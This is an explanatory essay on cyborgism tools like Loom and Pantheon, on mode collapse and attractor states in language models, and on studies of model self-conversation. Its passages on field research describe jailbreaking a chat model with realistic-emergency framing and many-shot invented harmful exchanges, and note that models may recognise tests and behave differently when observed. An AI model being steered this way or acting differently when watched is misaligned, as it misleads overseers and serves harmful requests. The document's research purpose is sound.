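The AI Safety Camp team used Loom in six projects in 2023. One project simulated an online forum for alignment researchers. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* (2023) says that the team's leader fell ill at the start and that participants came away with a better understanding of language models and many ideas for new interfaces. It does not measure whether the tools helped anyone do research faster. GPT-4 wrote most of the summary.

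The next substantial tool, which Kees and Sofia Vanhanen presented in *Pantheon Interface* (2024), reversed the roles. In this app, the user types a stream of thoughts and AI characters called daemons respond with questions and comments. Kees and Vanhanen described Pantheon as centred on the human and Loom as centred on the model, because Loom's users have to adapt to how a base model writes.

They had meant to use base models for the daemons and had written prompts for some interesting characters. But the user's notes looked nothing like those prompts, and the characters always collapsed into "chaotic nonsense" when given the notes. They used chat models for the daemons instead, and a base model only to suggest what the user might write next. This is awkward for cyborgism, because the sensitivity to context that makes a base model flexible in Loom made it unusable as a daemon with ordinary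 notes.

Pantheon also moved some of the selection from the human to the model. A default daemon generates a long list of possible comments, narrows it down, and shows the user only one. One early user looked through the discarded comments and thought many were better. The *Pantheon Interface* post replied that the daemons favoured surprising comments because chat models otherwise repeated themselves. By then Kees and Vanhanen expected to move on to other projects.

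Loom has kept a small following. celeste's *Loom* (2023), a plugin for the note-taking program Obsidian, has had about 6,300 downloads, with nine in the latest week on record. *textile* is a loom with an interface that looks like a Game Boy, and it works with chat models as well as base models. MIT CSAIL's *Conceptual Multiverse Demo* applies branching to decisions. The AI works through a series of questions about a task, and different answers lead to different results, so a user can compare decisions without reading many versions of the same paragraph.

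Coloom lets a human and an assistant both work on a base model's text. In the text about the loom, a person wrote the opening, GPT-4's base version wrote the two branches, and Claude added a short ending to one of them. That day, Claude had also built the backend of coloom, the kind of tool that Kees and janus had presented as an alternative to delegating work to AI. Claude worked from a plan that a person had drawn up with another Claude model.

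### Cyborgism now that agents do research

Autonomous agents now do much of the research at AI companies, which is strong evidence against cyborgism as a forecast of how models would be most useful. Janus expected the next models to help much more directly with alignment research, and thought cyborgism would keep giving its users a unique advantage. Models did become far more useful, but mostly after developers gave them the abilities that *Cyborgism* recommended leaving to people. No study has shown a comparable gain from steering base models by hand. Amdahl's law helps explain why, since the time a person spends reading each paragraph limits how much steering can speed up the work, while an agent can work through the night without that delay.

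The forecast's failure does not refute the safety argument. Kees and janus expected agents to become really valuable only shortly before they became dangerous, and the success of today's agents is compatible with that. This success also supports their view that goal-directedness, coherence, grounding and robustness were the important missing pieces, but it does not show that agents with all four will take control from people, which was the premise that made building them seem reckless.

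AI companies built agents anyway, which weakened the practical advice more than the argument behind it. A safety researcher who refuses to use an agent may now give up a lot of help without delaying anything. *Cyborgism* objected mainly to improving agents, and it accepts in a footnote that models with more goal-directed training would remain useful. A researcher can therefore accept its warning about building more capable agents and still use an existing one to check a proof or run an experiment.

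Using agents changes how much the person decides. Someone who picks the best of eight finished reports supplies at most 3 bits of information, however long the reports are, while someone who picks each of 20 paragraphs from eight options in Loom supplies up to 60. Written instructions can add much more in either case. But an agent makes many decisions that its user never sees, and Kees and janus worried that a model's own preferences could determine them.

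## Attractors and dispositions: what long interaction found and how it was checked

Model whisperers hold long, open-ended conversations with a model to learn what it tends to do when nobody gives it a task. They try one model in many settings, such as a story, a private conversation or a group chat, then put other models in the same settings and look for what recurs. In Act I, a project janus has written about, people and several AI models share a Discord server where they chat about their lives and debug software. Janus reports that this reveals which models notice nonsense, which fall into unstable states, and which keep acting as assistants when nobody wants one.

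### Field work and experiment

*Studying The Alien Mind* (2023) defends this work by comparing it with the study of animals. Jane Goodall spent years among wild chimpanzees and saw them use tools, which scientists had thought only humans did. Laboratory experiments alone would probably not have led to discoveries like this. The essay argues for both kinds of research, field work to find questions and experiments to answer them.

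The second step is unusually easy with a language model. A researcher can save a conversation, change one detail and run it again, and the first attempt won't affect the second. The essay's example is a chat model that sometimes gives illegal advice despite its training. The researcher finds a prompt that gets it to explain how to hotwire a car, then changes the location, the length of the message and how panicked the user sounds. If realistic emergencies seem to work best, the researcher can test that hypothesis on a large set of prompts.

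The comparison with Goodall is imperfect because a model's conversation partner writes half of the transcript. A researcher who expects a mystical or wounded character can bring one out without noticing, and critics say that leading prompts are fairly common among whisperers. People also tend to share the transcripts they find striking, which creates the same selection problem as curating a Loom text. Anyone with the full context can test whether a suggestive line produced the behaviour by deleting it in a new branch and seeing whether the behaviour remains. One reader of the essay worried that, because experiments on models take so little effort, researchers spend most of their time interpreting results and can easily go on studying their "pet theories".

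Long conversations have also produced theories of how chat models are organised. *A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology* (Kulveit, 2024), based mostly on conversations with Claude, distinguishes three layers. The surface layer consists of near-reflexes such as stock refusals. The middle layer is a character with stable traits, much like the Assistant in Anthropic's persona selection model. The deepest layer is the prediction machinery, which models the user as well as the character.

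Deeper layers can override shallower ones. If someone writes that life seems pointless, the model may first give a stock suggestion to seek help, then discuss the idea properly once they explain that they mean it philosophically. A very long prompt full of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions can override the character, because the prediction machinery continues the pattern. Kulveit admits that nobody has the tools to verify the theory. The theory may also be self-fulfilling, since a language model will readily act out whatever framework its user assumes.

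### "Are bugs real?"

Mode collapse is the best case for judging the method, because janus found it by playing with a model and other people could then measure it. *Mysteries of mode collapse* begins with the question "Are bugs real?", to which OpenAI's text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there was no one answer. It often gave the next token a probability above 99%. Janus first guessed that OpenAI's training examples had taught the model a diplomatic response to controversial questions.

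They then altered the reply partway through and let the model continue at temperature 0. After a one-word change, the reply still ended by leaving each individual to decide whether bugs are real. Next, janus inserted a claim that some people believe in bugs because they mistake shadows for substance. The model worked this into its argument and ended with exactly the same sentence as the original reply. After several more alterations, one reply reached a different conclusion, that bugs are probably real.

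Janus called such an ending an attractor, a term from dynamical systems, and defined attractors as "states that generated trajectories reliably converge to despite perturbations to the initial state". This is a stronger claim than mode collapse, because a model can heavily favour one answer without returning to it after the text is changed. Janus had found nothing similar in the base model, even at low temperatures. However, the demonstration consists of a few edits to replies to one question, and at temperature 0 each edit yields only one continuation.

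A second example made the diplomatic-reply explanation less likely. Janus asked for a story in the style of the forum 4chan, told by a lawyer hired by Google's chatbot LaMDA. In nearly every version, the lawyer walked out just as the story was getting started. OpenAI's training examples probably contained few stories like this, so the model had presumably not memorised the ending.

The most extreme case is one janus heard second-hand from Paul Christiano, who said that OpenAI had once accidentally gone too far in training a model to produce positive text, and that all its stories ended in wedding parties. Usually the plot led there fairly sensibly, but at least once the model inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding.

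### Random numbers and temperature

Janus also asked the models for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model davinci gave a fairly flat distribution with a slight peak at 42, while text-davinci-002 put much more probability on 97. With other wordings, its most likely answer changed, usually to 33 or 42, with a probability between about 10% and 70%. OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 from code-davinci-002, which behaved much like davinci, so the difference probably came from post-training.

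People are bad at choosing random numbers, so a good prediction of a person's answer shouldn't give every number the same probability. To rule out this explanation for the model's uneven answers, janus wrote prompts in which someone merely reports the roll of a fair die. Text-davinci-002 still gave the highest number a clearly higher probability than any other. Its distribution was much closer to flat when the prompt looked like a Python session. The model could therefore represent a random choice, though it didn't do so in ordinary conversation.

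Janus found that raising the temperature did not reverse the effect of post-training. This is evidence against the suggestion, which some people made to janus, that post-training had only lowered the temperature. If post-training had squared every probability and rescaled the results, as sampling at a temperature of 0.5 does, then sampling at 2 would take the square root and restore the original distribution exactly. But when janus raised the temperature to 1.4, the answers about bugs barely changed. They stayed close to the usual answer until 1.9, when they became incoherent.

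An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one token has a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives share 0.99%, and 50,000 nonsensical ones share the remaining 0.01%:

| Temperature | Favourite | Sensible alternatives | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 90.7% | 6.5% | 2.8% |
| 1.9 | 38.6% | 10.2% | 51.2% |

As temperature rises, nonsense overtakes the sensible alternatives before they become common, because there is so much more of it. Recovering the lost variety would require knowing which unlikely tokens make sense, and temperature does not distinguish those from nonsense.

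### The failed replication

Janus had wrongly blamed RLHF for mode collapse and corrected this in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). A commenter on the update suggested comparing davinci and text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had actually trained with RLHF. In March 2023, researchers at Conjecture, where janus had done the original work, published a small comparison of this kind, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*.

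Text-davinci-003 did not favour 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model, davinci, was not consistently more varied than the post-trained models. The researchers also gave davinci the opening of the lawyer story. The narrator left in six of ten continuations, so the abrupt exit was not peculiar to post-training. Three continuations got stuck repeating themselves. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model less varied, but janus's claim about base models was supposed to hold at low temperatures too.

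Gwern Branwen replied that post-training had obviously narrowed the models, despite what the graphs showed. He had spent an evening trying Japanese verse forms with text-davinci-003 without getting one usable poem, while text-davinci-002 had switched topics and forms without trouble. He thought the Conjecture researchers were measuring the wrong thing, because a model may have many possible next words and still end every story at a wedding, just as a chess grandmaster facing a weak player may have many good moves at every turn that all lead to victory.

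The entropy of a whole story splits into two parts:

H(story) = H(ending) + H(story | ending)

The second part measures how many different ways the model can reach a given ending. A story with 20 points at which eight wordings are equally likely has 60 bits of entropy even if the ending never changes. The entropy of a single next token may therefore stay high after the endings have stopped varying. One of the Conjecture researchers answered that they had never meant to call the mode collapse results wrong. They had tried to measure similarity of meaning but gave up because the software rated similar texts as far apart.

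### Later measurements of variety

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, measured something close to the variety of endings. They had base and instruction-tuned versions of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other features, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. Asking a tuned model for several different stories at once increased the variety, but not to the level of the base models.

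Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examined each stage of training, which nobody could do with OpenAI's models. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models, to generate 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks. The average distance in meaning between answers fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 in two finished models. For story prompts, variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in one finished model, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Gwern had described this pattern three years earlier.

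The changes at each stage, as percentages of the base model's variety, were:

| Model | Imitating examples | Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think learned from the step-by-step reasoning of only two other models, which probably explains its steep early loss. Most of the loss came from imitation, the kind of training OpenAI used for text-davinci-002. This supports janus's observation and weakens the case for blaming RLHF. It does not rule out reinforcement learning in general as a cause, because the RL-Zero models were much weaker and wrote no better than the base model on story prompts. Their training did not reward good stories, so it was unlikely to narrow their stories.

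When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained on one set of programming problems, because the base model's variety had consisted mostly of different mistakes. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the drop remained. Karouzos and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Verine and colleagues, which found that raising the temperature cannot recover variety lost in training, as janus had argued from one question at two temperature settings.

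Neither Springer and colleagues nor Karouzos and colleagues altered a text halfway through to see whether it would return to the same ending. There is now good evidence for mode collapse, at least in open models, but the claim that text-davinci-002 had attractors still rests on janus's own edits.

### Claude talking to Claude

The best-known attractor in a chat model is the "spiritual bliss" attractor, which Anthropic described in May 2025 in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4, the document describing its tests of the model. Researchers had let two copies of Claude talk to each other without a task. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the person who ran the experiment recalls that basically all the conversations moved quickly to consciousness, then into spirals of gratitude, and finally into something like bliss. A passage of the system card quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2025)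 describes "increasingly abstract and joyous spiritual or meditative expressions".

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the open-ended conversations followed this course. According to a passage of the system card reproduced by Nautilus, Anthropic also found the state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests where Claude had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. The lower figure is arguably better evidence of an attractor in janus's sense, because those conversations started on something else and Claude had a reason to stick to it.

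Scott Alexander's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) attributes the pattern to a slight bias in Claude towards spiritual topics, which grows as each copy builds on the other's output. If each turn multiplied the odds of a spiritual reply by 1.2, a 1% chance would become about 99% after 50 turns. *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* discusses another possibility, that two agreeable speakers drift towards statements neither can contradict, such as "everything is one". This may well contribute, but if it were enough, nearly any pair of agreeable chatbots should end up in the same state.

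In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had seven models each hold 60-message conversations with a copy of itself. Four reached the spiritual stage in the first half and stayed there: Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not reach it. So the tendency is not unique to Claude, and not all Claude models share it. One weakness is that Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, also classified the conversations, using stages that earlier work had drawn up to describe the bliss state.

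Other models show different patterns. For *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a researcher working under Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan let copies of various models talk to each other for 30 turns from five opening prompts. GPT-5.2 kept designing systems and procedures. When it was told not to design frameworks or decision trees, the conversation began normally but had produced a branching decision scheme by turn 22. When it was also told to talk about climbing, it stayed on that topic in all three runs, though in very technical detail. Olmo had no one typical end state.

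A reader checked the researcher's published transcripts and commented on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* that the copies of Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to write from the start as if they were two AIs talking to each other. The reader suspected that the researcher had given them a different opening instruction from the one reported. A reader of *Mapping LLM attractor states*, a study of DeepSeek V3, similarly suggested that the study's clusters might come from the question used to probe the model, and proposed trying a very different one.

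Ko and Geiping used debates instead of free conversation. They had pairs of models discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, converted the final replies into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and scored each model A by

S(A) = D / W

where W is the average squared distance of A's final replies from their own centre, and D is the average squared distance from those replies to the nearest other model's. Every score was above 1, from 1.50 to 4.08, and Ko and Geiping took this to mean that each model ends in its own region. But D equals W plus the other model's spread plus the squared distance between the two centres. The score is therefore above 1 even if two models' replies overlap completely.

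Their other evidence is more convincing. Conversations started close together and moved apart according to which model was speaking, even when the speakers had neutral roles, and repeated runs ended in similar places. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the models didn't influence each other equally. Claude Haiku drew its partners towards commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. Whisperers who watch several models in a group chat are therefore seeing a real effect, but they can't attribute everything a model does there to the model itself.

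### Personalities and predictions

Claims about the personalities of individual models are harder to check than claims about where conversations end. Much of janus's recent work makes claims about personality, as does the work of Anima, also known as Anima Labs. Gwern's *‘AI mode collapse’ directory* lists a 2026 conversation by Flipper and Antra Tessera on the "phenomenology of digital minds", or what it might be like to be a model. Measuring the variety of a model's outputs cannot answer that question.

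Critics often accuse whisperers of anthropomorphism. *Studying The Alien Mind* accepts the danger but argues that conventional research has the same problem. It criticises an Anthropic study that asked models whether they would agree with various political and religious statements. Such a questionnaire treats the model as one person with settled opinions, although a different prompt can produce a different character. The results of Lopez-Sola and colleagues partly support this criticism, since only some stated views seem to change with the role. Models told that they were philosophers moved towards a spiritual view of reality, and those told that they were tax accountants moved towards hierarchy and a human-centred view of nature. Neither role had much effect on their ratings of how good or safe the world is.

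Critics have also asked whether anyone in these circles has tried to prove the ideas wrong or made a bold prediction. The Act I proposal did acknowledge one way it could fail, since behaviours seen in models of GPT-4's level might not carry over to the next generation. Later tests by Anthropic gave mixed evidence on this. According to the summary in *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. The most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%), performativity for Opus 4.6 (about 46%), and uncertainty for Claude Mythos Preview (about 50%). Newer models still converged on particular topics, but knowing an older model's most common topic would not have helped predict theirs.

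More recently, defenders of field work have argued that models increasingly recognise when researchers are testing them, so their behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere. *Naturalism in the study of LLMs* quotes a defence of "LLM naturalism" with the conclusion that patient observation now matters more. But a model that can recognise a test may also recognise that it is on a Discord server full of people who study models, so observation avoids the problem only when the conversation would have happened even if nobody were studying the model.
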